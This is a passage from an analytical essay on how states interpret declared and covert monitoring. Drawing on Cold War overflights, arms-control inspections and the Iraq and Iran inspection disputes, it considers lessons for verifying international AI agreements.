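They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last choice. When the two were level and the participant had last chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. After both participants had chosen Safe in a round, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so those who were behind took more risks. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each participant's first choice. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Since Fernández Domingos and Han did not predict the pattern, another experiment would have to confirm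 it before anyone relied on it to design a treaty.

They also built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. It reproduced the broad differences between the groups, with players who copy their rival's last move doing well when risks were high. But the best-fitting version gave success very little influence on which strategies spread and allowed a good deal of random behaviour, so the fit only weakly supports the explanation.

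Participants always saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the experiment cannot show whether less information would have made them more careful, as some of the race models predict. It does suggest that prompt, accurate reporting carries a danger. If a monitoring body announced that one state had broken a safety rule, the other might copy the violation even though it had interpreted the announcement correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han list better monitoring among the ways to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but leave testing it to future experiments.

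### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares declared with covert monitoring between states. A wargame could come closer than a survey, because teams have time to form suspicions and act on them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three people who had run 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players represent governments and AI companies. Theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to ensure trust, and deception was common.

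In a world like the game's, a watched state that suspected espionage would often be right. But the game's designers wanted to explore possible futures and teach players about the risks, so they had no reason to vary how teams learned that someone was watching them. The impressions also come from the facilitators' memories of games played over almost four years.

A direct test would randomly assign teams to declared, covert or ambiguous monitoring, and separately make some monitors harmless and others hostile. In the covert condition, some teams would discover the monitoring and others would not. Before and after each event, every team would estimate the probability that its monitor meant harm. Because the experimenters would know which monitors were hostile, they could count both false alarms and cases of misplaced trust.

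Such a test would need about 290 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misreading from 30% of teams to 20%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. For comparison, the organisers of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 games.

Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit in such numbers, but they are weak stand-ins for governments. They decide within minutes, for small sums, and nobody will blame them years later for having trusted an enemy. A government has agencies that disagree, remembers past deceptions for a long time, and can investigate a suspicious device before deciding what to do. Some of these differences would make a government more suspicious than a volunteer and others less, so it is hard to know how to adjust the results.

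Role-playing does not fully solve the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one US party to playing one of the other. Such players may do no better at imagining how a rival state's security service would see an inspector.

AI models could play thousands of games at little cost. But they learned from published accounts of past crises, and may repeat the claims in those accounts about how suspicious governments behave. They also face no consequences if they are wrong. Former inspectors and security officials would make better players, but an experimenter probably couldn't recruit enough of them for even a few dozen teams.

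## Cold War overflights, satellites and notifications

No experiment has put real governments under both open and hidden monitoring, but the Cold War came close. The United States photographed the Soviet Union from spy planes and satellites, and the two countries proposed, refused and eventually accepted several kinds of inspection. Declassified records and memoirs show how Soviet leaders interpreted some of this. But technology and political relations also changed from case to case, so the effect of openness cannot be isolated.

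### An open offer that Moscow took for espionage

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air and take the pictures home to study (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, 1955). Under the plan, which became known as Open Skies, the monitoring would have been declared and reciprocal. Eisenhower presented it as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards disarmament under inspection.

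Nikita Khrushchev, already the dominant Soviet leader, rejected the idea at a buffet the same evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave armaments unchanged. But he also told Eisenhower that he was convinced of the president's sincerity.

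If Khrushchev meant that, he was objecting to what the photographs would reveal, not misreading Eisenhower's motives. Eisenhower tried to win over Marshal Georgy Zhukov, a leading Soviet commander in the Second World War, by remarking that Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial pictures of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. The remark supported their case as much as Eisenhower's, because such useful pictures would also help someone plan a war.

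Khrushchev also feared that the West might launch a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was, according to his son, Sergei Khrushchev (2000). He could not tell the Americans this, and his refusal led Western negotiators to suspect that he was hiding something very dangerous. Eisenhower had given him a brochure of sample photographs, taken from about six miles up, that were clear enough to show a man reading a newspaper in his yard. The pictures convinced Khrushchev that he had to keep American planes out.

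In *Cold War in Space*, a history of reconnaissance satellites, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues instead that Soviet spies had already penetrated the American government, so Moscow had less to gain from the exchange. Both explanations may be right. Bohlen wrote his account at the time but could record only what Khrushchev chose to tell the president. Sergei Khrushchev knew his father's private worries but was 20 during the summit and published his memoir 45 years later.

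The fear of attack had some basis. Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, urged the president to approve reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union and to consider striking first. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was also finishing a spy plane designed to fly over the country without permission. Muszyński-Sulima sees the Geneva offer as an attempt to make such flights legal. If so, Khrushchev was right that Open Skies served American intelligence, though that was not its only purpose.

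### Spy planes that Soviet radar could see

The CIA's new plane, the U-2, first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Agency officials expected it to pass almost unnoticed, but according to the CIA's *The U-2 Program*, Soviet radar detected and tracked the planes, which made five deep incursions in ten days, flying at about 20 kilometres. They photographed bomber bases near Moscow and a submarine shipyard near Leningrad.

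Khrushchev learned of the first flight that morning. He still went to the American embassy's Independence Day reception, where he toasted Eisenhower's health and did not mention the plane. Six days later his government protested in the Soviet Embassy's *Soviet Note No. 23* (1956), which listed dates, times and cities along the routes and correctly called the flights deliberate reconnaissance.

The Soviet government mistook the aircraft for twin-engine bombers. In its note, it also blamed "certain circles in the United States" that wanted to spoil relations, although Eisenhower himself had authorised the flights. This may have been an honest mistake or a polite way to let the president disown the flights. The Soviet government also pointed out that General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force's chief of staff, had been in West Germany at the time. But Eisenhower had approved the flights before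 Twining left for a visit to Moscow that summer, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

In private, Khrushchev worried most that the intruding plane might carry an atomic bomb. The aircraft designer Andrey Tupolev told him this was impossible, because a plane that flew so high had to be so light that it could lift little more than a camera. This dispelled the most dangerous suspicion without any help from Washington. A government that found unknown software in a data centre would have no such physical limit to reason from.

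The flights were never a complete secret from the public. *Soviet Protest Rejected* (1956), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that the Soviet ambassador told reporters about the protest as he left the State Department, and that a US Air Force spokesman unofficially denied the charge. The USSR also complained to the president of the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956 from the Representative* (1956). The formal US reply denied that any American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union. The CIA's *First U-2 Flights Over the Soviet Union* calls this truthful, since the U-2s belonged to the agency and not to the armed forces.

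Moscow protested again after a flight in March 1958. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Soviet ambassador that American military personnel had new instructions to keep their aircraft away from Soviet territory. Three weeks later, Moscow called the American reply unsatisfactory. These protests contradict Muszyński-Sulima's statement that the Soviet Union never officially protested against the U-2.

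Khrushchev mostly kept quiet about the overflights, though. His son Sergei recalls that he thought the Americans must be laughing at Soviet impotence and would only enjoy it more if he complained. Eisenhower expected him to raise the flights when they met at Camp David in 1959, but he did not. Sergei thinks Eisenhower may have concluded that Moscow had learned to live with them. The silence could therefore mislead the watching government as well.

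On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived. American officials announced that a weather research plane had been lost over Turkey. Khrushchev waited until they had committed to this story, then revealed that he had the pilot, the camera and the film.

The Soviet government had known about the flights for almost four years. In 1960 the proof became public, and Eisenhower had to decide whether to accept responsibility. Khrushchev at first gave him a chance to avoid it, declaring at a reception that he still wanted friendship with the American people. A State Department history concludes that Khrushchev would have gone ahead with a planned summit in Paris if Eisenhower had denied knowing about the programme and the United States had apologised.

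Washington instead admitted that the president had approved the flight, and implied that flights might continue until the Soviet Union opened its borders to inspection. This enraged Khrushchev, according to his son. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Down*, Eisenhower said in Paris on 16 May that the flights had stopped and would not resume. But he refused to apologise. Khrushchev withdrew Eisenhower's invitation to visit the Soviet Union, and the summit collapsed.

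The admission gave Moscow accurate information about who was behind the flights and why, yet relations got worse. It came after years of denial, and the Soviet Union had never consented to the flights. If a government admits to covert monitoring only after the watched state discovers it, it should not expect the benefits of having declared the monitoring from the start.

### When rivals keep each other's secrets

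In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson distinguishes knowing about an act from acknowledging it, and argues that rivals sometimes hide each other's covert actions to stop a conflict from growing. Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019) illustrates this with the Korean War. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and American intelligence knew it. Washington said nothing, because publicity might have strengthened those at home who wanted a wider war. Each side also took the other's secrecy as a sign that it wanted to keep the fighting limited.

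John Schuessler, a reviewer in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), reports that this explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. He also sees a tension in it, because a wider war must be so costly that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they will keep secrets to prevent it. All 16 were interventions in wars, so applying the theory to spy planes in peacetime extends it beyond the book's evidence.

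The events of 1960 support part of Carson's argument. Khrushchev knew about the flights and had tolerated them in private, but they wrecked a summit once Eisenhower acknowledged them and both leaders had to answer for them in public.

The earlier silence is harder to see as cooperation. In 1956 the Soviet Union complained to journalists and the United Nations. Its air force kept trying to intercept the planes, and one pilot died in an attempt in April 1960. On 1 May, commanders ordered the pilot of an unarmed fighter to ram the U-2. Khrushchev seems to have kept quiet mostly because he was embarrassed that he could not stop the flights, and he publicised them as soon as he could. The Americans also had an ordinary reason for secrecy, since they wanted to continue an operation that broke international law. The case only partly supports Carson's theory. It also shows that a watched state's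 silence is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed the monitoring or doesn't mind it.

Secrecy also made the U-2's findings less useful at home. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range bombers than the United States. The planes photographed all the major Soviet strategic airfields, and the photographs showed none of the roughly one hundred modern bombers that the US Air Force had estimated. But Eisenhower could not reveal the source to most members of Congress, so they doubted the CIA's figures and kept military budgets high.

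### Satellites that neither side would name

In August 1960, the United States recovered its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. The programme, Corona, was disguised as a scientific project. Muszyński-Sulima reports that before this mission the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961. A month after the mission, it expected 10 to 25.

Moscow seems to have known about the satellites and initially argued that they were illegal. This position was awkward because Sputnik had crossed the United States in 1957 without permission. Muszyński-Sulima dates the end of the Soviet protests to 1963, when the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites. A UN register already made satellite launches public, but governments could conceal the satellites' purpose. Each superpower could therefore tolerate the other's satellites without publicly admitting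 that its territory could be photographed.

Two agreements in 1972 turned this tolerance into law. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both allowed each side to check compliance by "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them by deliberate concealment. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, explained that Washington and Moscow both understood the phrase and that "we'll avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way". The United States did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978.

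American reconnaissance satellites are the strongest counterexample to the claim that watched states read only declared monitoring correctly. Soviet leaders seem to have understood well enough who operated the satellites and what they were for, even though Washington would not announce them. It probably helped that the satellites put no pilot or equipment on Soviet soil and that the Soviet Union could watch the United States in the same way. It probably also helped that each side knew the other would notice preparations for an attack, which is how Early and Gartzke explain the lower rate of serious disputes among states with satellites.

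The evidence about Soviet beliefs is thin because most of the relevant Russian archives remain closed, so historians have to infer those beliefs from Soviet actions. Satellite images could also help the United States choose targets, as Soviet officers surely realised. Soviet leaders may have tolerated the satellites without ever thinking them harmless, because they could not stop the flights and wanted to make their own. The case shows that a state can tolerate unannounced monitoring if it can work out what the monitoring is and do the same in return. A state with no satellites of its own might have reacted differently.

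An agreement on AI could borrow from the 1972 rules by protecting satellites and banning deliberate concealment of data centres. But those rules did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. With a similar exception, a state could keep its smaller clusters in ordinary air-cooled buildings, where satellites can detect little. A second US–Soviet agreement, signed in 1979, went further by requiring some aircraft and missiles to have visible features that showed what they could do. An AI agreement might similarly require large clusters to use a recognisable type of outdoor cooling.

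### Declared routines and how they ended

By the 1980s, governments were ready to try the kind of openness that Khrushchev had refused. The table compares three agreements that relied on it.

| | Stockholm Document (1986) | Open Skies Treaty (1992) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military exercises in Europe | Observation flights from North America to Russia | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons |
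| Main routine | Notice 42 days before an exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Agreed yearly quotas of flights over each country | Data exchanges every six months, with notifications in between |
| Notice of a visit | 36 hours | 72 hours | 32 hours |
| Yearly limit | Three inspections in each state | 42 flights over the United States and 42 over Russia and Belarus together | 18 inspections by each side |
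| Protection for secrets | Host could close sensitive places | Cameras could not show details smaller than 30 centimetres | Host could cover warheads while inspectors counted them |

Thirty-five states, including both superpowers, adopted the Stockholm Document to reduce the risk that anyone would mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. A state that had doubts about an exercise could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. In August 1986, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm to announce that his country would accept such inspections. American officers carried out the first one a year later, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

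The Soviet Union thus accepted foreign inspectors thirty years after calling Open Skies a means of gathering intelligence. The Stockholm rules were narrower than Eisenhower's offer, but Mikhail Gorbachev was also trying to improve relations with the West, so it is hard to tell how much the narrower rules contributed to Soviet acceptance. Cold War critics complained that arms control was possible only between states that got on too well to need it. Perkovich replies in *No Losers* that arms control and good relations can strengthen each other, because pursuing restraint can itself improve relations. The early inspections fit his account, but they would look much the same if better relations alone had made them possible.

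The Open Skies Treaty revived Eisenhower's idea in a more controlled form. The host could examine the aircraft and its cameras before the flight and send its own people aboard, and every member could obtain copies of the images. These rules gave the watched state something close to the demonstrable control that Vaynman recommends. Members flew more than 1,500 missions after the treaty took effect in 2002.

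Those safeguards did not keep the two largest members in the treaty. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and refused flights close to the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States restricted some Russian flights in return, then left in November 2020, claiming that Russia appeared to be using the images to plan strikes on critical infrastructure. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their images to Washington, and left in December 2021 without the guarantees it wanted.

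Both governments worried about how pictures that the treaty allowed might be used, and neither claimed that the other had hidden a camera. Defenders of the treaty pointed out that satellites already showed much of the same infrastructure, so the flights can have added little to the danger. Without access to Russian war plans, outsiders cannot tell whether the American charge was a misreading. The dispute shows that declaring how a monitor collects information will not reassure a state about how it will be used later.

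Monitoring under New START was even more routine. The United States and Russia exchanged figures on their missiles and bombers twice a year and reported when individual weapons moved. By early 2023, they had exchanged about 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. Inspectors could also check serial numbers, much as a monitoring body might check those on AI chips.

The COVID-19 pandemic halted the inspections in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. President Vladimir Putin said that NATO specialists had helped Ukraine prepare drones for attacks on Russian bomber bases, and that it made no sense to let Americans inspect such places. The fear that inspectors identify targets was old, but Russia was now at war and Ukrainian drones had hit one of the bases. Putin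 described the inspections as a threat despite years of uneventful visits, though he may have had other reasons for ending them, such as pressuring Washington over its support for Ukraine.

The United States and Russia both said they would stay within New START's limits, and Russia agreed to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States stopped sending New START notifications in June 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost three years after its data exchanges had stopped. Each country continued to monitor the other by satellite throughout, because this didn't require the other's cooperation. The treaty's commitment not to interfere with those satellites expired with it.

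### A notice that never reached the radar crews

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. They had told thirty countries in advance, including Russia. The Russian Foreign Ministry received the notice in time but failed to pass it to the military.

The crew of an early-warning radar near Murmansk thought the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russian radar with an electromagnetic pulse at the start of a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Russian forces had about ten minutes to decide whether to respond, and they spent eight of them tracking the rocket. It was heading out to sea and landed near Spitsbergen, as planned, 24 minutes after launch.

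The rocket was not monitoring Russia, so the incident is evidence about advance notice in general. According to a Russian general who later spoke to the press anonymously, the Norwegian message had asked the authorities to warn seafarers. Foreign Ministry officials took this literally, so the radar crews did not know about the launch, although sailors did.

Analysts disagree about how close the incident came to disaster. Those who rank it among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age note that it is the only known case in which a nuclear-armed state activated its leader's briefcase in response to a possible attack. Russian submarine commanders also received orders to prepare for retaliation. Sceptics reply that the warning system worked, since it tracked the rocket and identified its course, and the alert ended without a launch order. They also doubt that any Russian president would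 have started a nuclear war over one missile when relations with Washington were fairly good. Some suspect that Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used the briefcase, exaggerated the episode to distract from the war in Chechnya.

The records that could settle the dispute are not public. The activated briefcase shows that the alarm reached Yeltsin, but not that he seriously considered a launch. The sceptics' case also depends heavily on the calm political conditions of 1995, and the same clerical mistake would have been far more dangerous during a crisis.

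Officials redesigned the notification procedures afterwards. An AI monitoring body could face the same problem if it told a foreign ministry about a new sensor, but the data centre's security staff found it without having been warned. To avoid this, it could send each notice directly to the people who would raise the alarm, and wait for them to confirm receipt before installing anything.

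## Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran

Better delivery of notices would not have helped in Iraq, because its government knew the UN weapons inspectors' mandate and dealt with them for more than seven years. It still believed, correctly in some cases, that they were working for Washington.

### Inspections that Iraq could not safely refuse

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq gave up the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Hymans (2014) notes that the United States had wanted UNSCOM to run all the inspections. Under the compromise, UNSCOM could oversee the IAEA's work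 in Iraq and assign it tasks.

The burden of proof lay with Iraq. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq had to declare everything, the inspectors checked its declarations, and the Security Council would then decide whether to lift economic sanctions. Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war, so it badly needed the sanctions lifted. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the pressure on Iraq that draws on captured Iraqi records, adds that a breach of the resolution would have legally ended the ceasefire.

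This monitoring was declared, but Iraq had agreed to it under threat of war. A government in that position has more reason than a willing partner to wonder what else the inspectors want.

### Listening to Saddam's guards

UNSCOM came to suspect that the forces protecting Iraqi President Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried off-the-shelf equipment that recorded those forces' coded radio messages. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings.

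Participants disagree about who controlled this operation. An account posted by Global Policy Forum quotes Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's former head, as saying that UN inspectors ran it. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, said this was true at first, but that the United States took control in April 1998 with the approval of Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler. By July, according to Ritter, the system was largely automatic and Americans could listen remotely. A team member said the team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. Baghdad could not check this, and would have been foolish to assume that the three governments also discarded such information.

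A second operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. Gellman (1999), citing government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. American technicians hid antennas in the equipment they installed to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999). Officials had considered the risk that this might discredit international arms control and decided to take it, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999).

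The evidence is stronger for the interception of the security forces' radio messages, which the US government confirmed, than for the hidden antennas, which it never directly confirmed. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said that everything the US did was meant to help UNSCOM find concealed weapons, but would not comment on the claim that the US had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

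TIME described a gradual slide into espionage that began when Iraq obstructed inspectors and they looked for other ways to do their job. It peaked in March 1998, when a specially trained operative from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as a member of an UNSCOM team. An AI monitoring body could slide into espionage in the same way. If a state blocked access to a data centre, the inspectors might ask a friendly intelligence agency for help, and the agency would supply equipment but also pursue its own interests.

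### How Baghdad interpreted the inspectors

Iraq had been calling UNSCOM an American-supervised intelligence operation for some time before the spying became public, according to Democracy Now!'s *Was Saddam Correct in Alleging U.S. Espionage?* On 5 August 1998, Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating. It briefly reversed that decision in November, but the inspectors left on 16 December, the day before American and British air strikes began. The first newspaper reports of the spying appeared on 6 January 1999, so publicity cannot have caused the breakdown, though suspicion of spying may have contributed.

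The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* cites newspaper reports that disagree about what the UN knew. One claimed that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had convincing evidence of the eavesdropping, and another that he had told his staff he knew nothing about it. Despite the conflicting reports, an Iraqi ambassador quoted in The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* said the accusations proved to the world that his country's grievances were justified.

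Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and coalition forces captured the recordings in 2003. They suggest that his distrust began with the lack of sanctions relief rather than with espionage. In August 1991, four months after the resolution, he complained that he had given up his weapons and had not received even a piece of bread in return. When UNSCOM reopened questions about missiles in early 1995, he worried that the questions were "nothing but excuses". That June, he and his advisers still felt the inspections were a cover for prolonging the sanctions. He later told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

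These beliefs were not equally accurate.

| What Iraqi leaders believed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| American intelligence was listening through the inspections | Correct from 1996 at the latest |
| UNSCOM worked for the United States | Partly correct: Washington used it, but one operation was hidden from UNSCOM itself |
| No amount of compliance would end the sanctions | Doubtful at first, when France and Russia favoured gradual relief; largely correct from 1997 |
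| Inspectors kept old questions open to go on earning high UN salaries | A suspicion that some advisers voiced without proof |

The third belief became largely correct in March 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that Iraq would earn sanctions relief by giving up its weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam from power. An announcement about the inspectors' methods could not have changed his mind about this belief, because Washington's public position already supported it.

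Some of UNSCOM's own leaders did not know what the Americans were doing, so it was wrong to believe that UNSCOM as a whole was a tool of American intelligence. But a government would have made a more dangerous mistake by assuming that every inspector was a neutral technician.

Coe and Vaynman apply their theory to Iraq, arguing that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to organise Saddam's overthrow. This explanation fits the later 1990s well, when inspectors asked to enter his palaces, but fits the early years less well, because Iraq was then hiding evidence of real weapons programmes.

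### Destroying the weapons and the proof

Iraq's conduct in turn misled the governments watching it. Their mistake about Iraq and Iraq's mistake about the monitoring reinforced each other.

Iraqi leaders expected the 1991 inspections to last a few weeks. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, a central figure in the weapons programmes, advised declaring only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. The inspectors were far more thorough than Baghdad had expected. In July Saddam ordered officials to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). They also destroyed the records that could have shown the weapons were gone, which left Iraq with little evidence when it later tried to demonstrate that it had complied.

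Much of what Iraq later hid was past work. It hid papers on the fuel for its Scud missiles because they would have revealed that it had once made an ingredient itself. At Rashdiya, where scientists had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the laboratory, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. In September 1991 Iraqi guards tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents on nuclear weapons work. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge research, at first thought Iraq was hiding the programme so that it could revive it one day. By 1993 he had concluded that the deceptions were increasingly a reaction to foreign pressure.

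A laboratory that trained a forbidden AI model, then panicked and deleted the model and its logs, would face the same problem, because nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy. An agreement could reduce this problem by giving states time to declare old violations without penalty and by having inspectors present when anything was deleted. Iraq had no such incentive to declare violations, and its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

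On 7 August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials worked out what he knew and decided to disclose it before he did. They packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and on 18 August hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. Iraq could then blame Kamil for hiding everything.

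CIA analysts later judged that Iraq had handed over the papers in a genuine attempt to disclose its weapons programs, and found that its major concealment had ended that year. At the time, however, the handover made inspectors more suspicious. Some of the papers revealed biological weapons work that the UN had not suspected, including work on missile warheads, so the inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden from them. UNSCOM opened a new investigation into Iraq's methods of concealment and asked to visit more military sites and palaces. Iraqi leaders took the new requests as proof that the search for weapons was a pretext for removing them from power.

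An invented example shows why an honest disclosure can raise suspicion. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that Iraq has an active weapons programme, and that inspectors would find such a programme 80% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to about 17%. Now suppose the analysts conclude, from the weapons documents Iraq disclosed at a chicken farm in 1995, that Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would find a programme only 30% of the time. The same empty search then leaves the probability at about 41%, so the analysts are right to be less reassured by it. If they made an error, it was to keep assuming that Iraq must still be hiding something because it had hidden so much before.

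The two sides thus went through something close to the feedback loop that Daley fears for AI: doubt led to more intrusive inspections, which led to more resistance. By the summer of 1998, Saddam was telling his closest colleagues that Iraq had no banned weapons left, "not even one screw".

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new body, and their chief, Hans Blix, found Iraqi officials almost frantic in their search for evidence to give him. Even Iraq's efforts to comply now looked like cheating. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented, as proof of obstruction, an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to nerve agents. The United States invaded the following month and found no active weapons programme. A later Pentagon study, summarised in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded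 that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misinterpreted the conversation, which was part of Iraq's strategy of cooperation.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The CIA examined its own failure in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret paper of January 2006. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington, waited almost six years for the agency to release it. *Misreading Intentions* faulted CIA analysts for not looking at events "through an Iraqi prism", that is, as a paranoid dictatorship would see them. According to passages quoted by TIME (2012), Iraq's moves towards openness were clumsy but genuine, and analysts find it hard to set aside what they know about a proven deceiver.

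This account focuses on outside perception more than on the choices target states face. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) starts from the Iraqi leaders' problem. Revealing more about past weapons made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. She adds that the leaders could not fully control the people who carried out their decisions. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but she finds that officials still acted as if they had something to hide. They feared that a new disclosure would anger him even if he had authorised it.

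The two accounts agree that Iraq had disarmed and that outsiders failed to see it, but they differ over why Iraq kept looking guilty after 1995. According to the CIA, Iraq had changed its policy and Western analysts could not recognise the change. Braut-Hegghammer argues that there was less of a change to recognise, because frightened officials were not doing what the new policy required. If she is right, even a perceptive analyst in Washington would have seen evasive behaviour, and would have needed to know a good deal about the internal politics of the Iraqi government to explain it.

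*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on her argument but objects that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. It argues that the outside powers made disclosure pointless by never convincing Iraq that they would reward it. In the mid-1990s, Iraq tended to admit what it thought its opponents already knew and hide the rest, which supports this view. The theory is less able to explain why Saddam let inspectors back in in 2002, when he had strong reason to expect an attack.

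A rival explanation is that Saddam wanted people to think he had weapons. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had lied to keep Iran unsure whether he had any, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, also concluded that he saw a need to bluff Iran and found the UN's inconclusive reports useful. But Kerr (2006), in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, points out that the CIA retrospective found no sign of a concerted effort to maintain this illusion among Iraq's neighbours.

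The recordings made before the war seem better evidence than the explanation Saddam later gave his captors, since he may have preferred to look cunning rather than helpless. In the recordings, he and his advisers worry constantly about sanctions and about what their opponents know. The disagreement matters for AI because a state that wants its rivals to overestimate its computing power would gain from an inconclusive inspection, and reassuring it about the inspectors' motives would not make it more open.

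Any of these explanations could apply to AI laboratories. The director of a state laboratory who had secretly exceeded a compute limit might give the national government false records, which it would then pass to the monitoring body in good faith. Inspectors who discovered the discrepancy would probably blame the government. Direct, protected channels to laboratory staff might help inspectors tell whether the director or the government was responsible for the deception, though the watched state might see such channels as a way to recruit informants.

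### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

Iran's dispute with the IAEA raises the same fears, this time about a permanent and better-established inspectorate. On 12 June 2025 the agency's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, striking nuclear sites and killing scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed the facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within days, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Under the law, which took effect on 2 July, inspectors could visit only with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

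Iranian officials accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of providing a pretext for the attack with a critical report. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and that the report could not justify military action. Iranian media also published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists. This much more serious charge remained an allegation. Israel's killing of Iranian scientists shows that it knew who they were, but does not establish how it identified them.

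Even without leaking anything, the agency could have enabled an attack through its reports, which governments and journalists read closely. The reports described how much enriched uranium was at inspected sites, and an attacker could use those figures to decide when to strike. An attacker had less need of the reports to find targets, because American, British and French leaders had publicly exposed the Fordow plant in 2009 using their own intelligence, and satellites could photograph the other sites. The inspections may therefore have partly served Iran's enemies, as Iran claims, even if the inspectors did not intend it.

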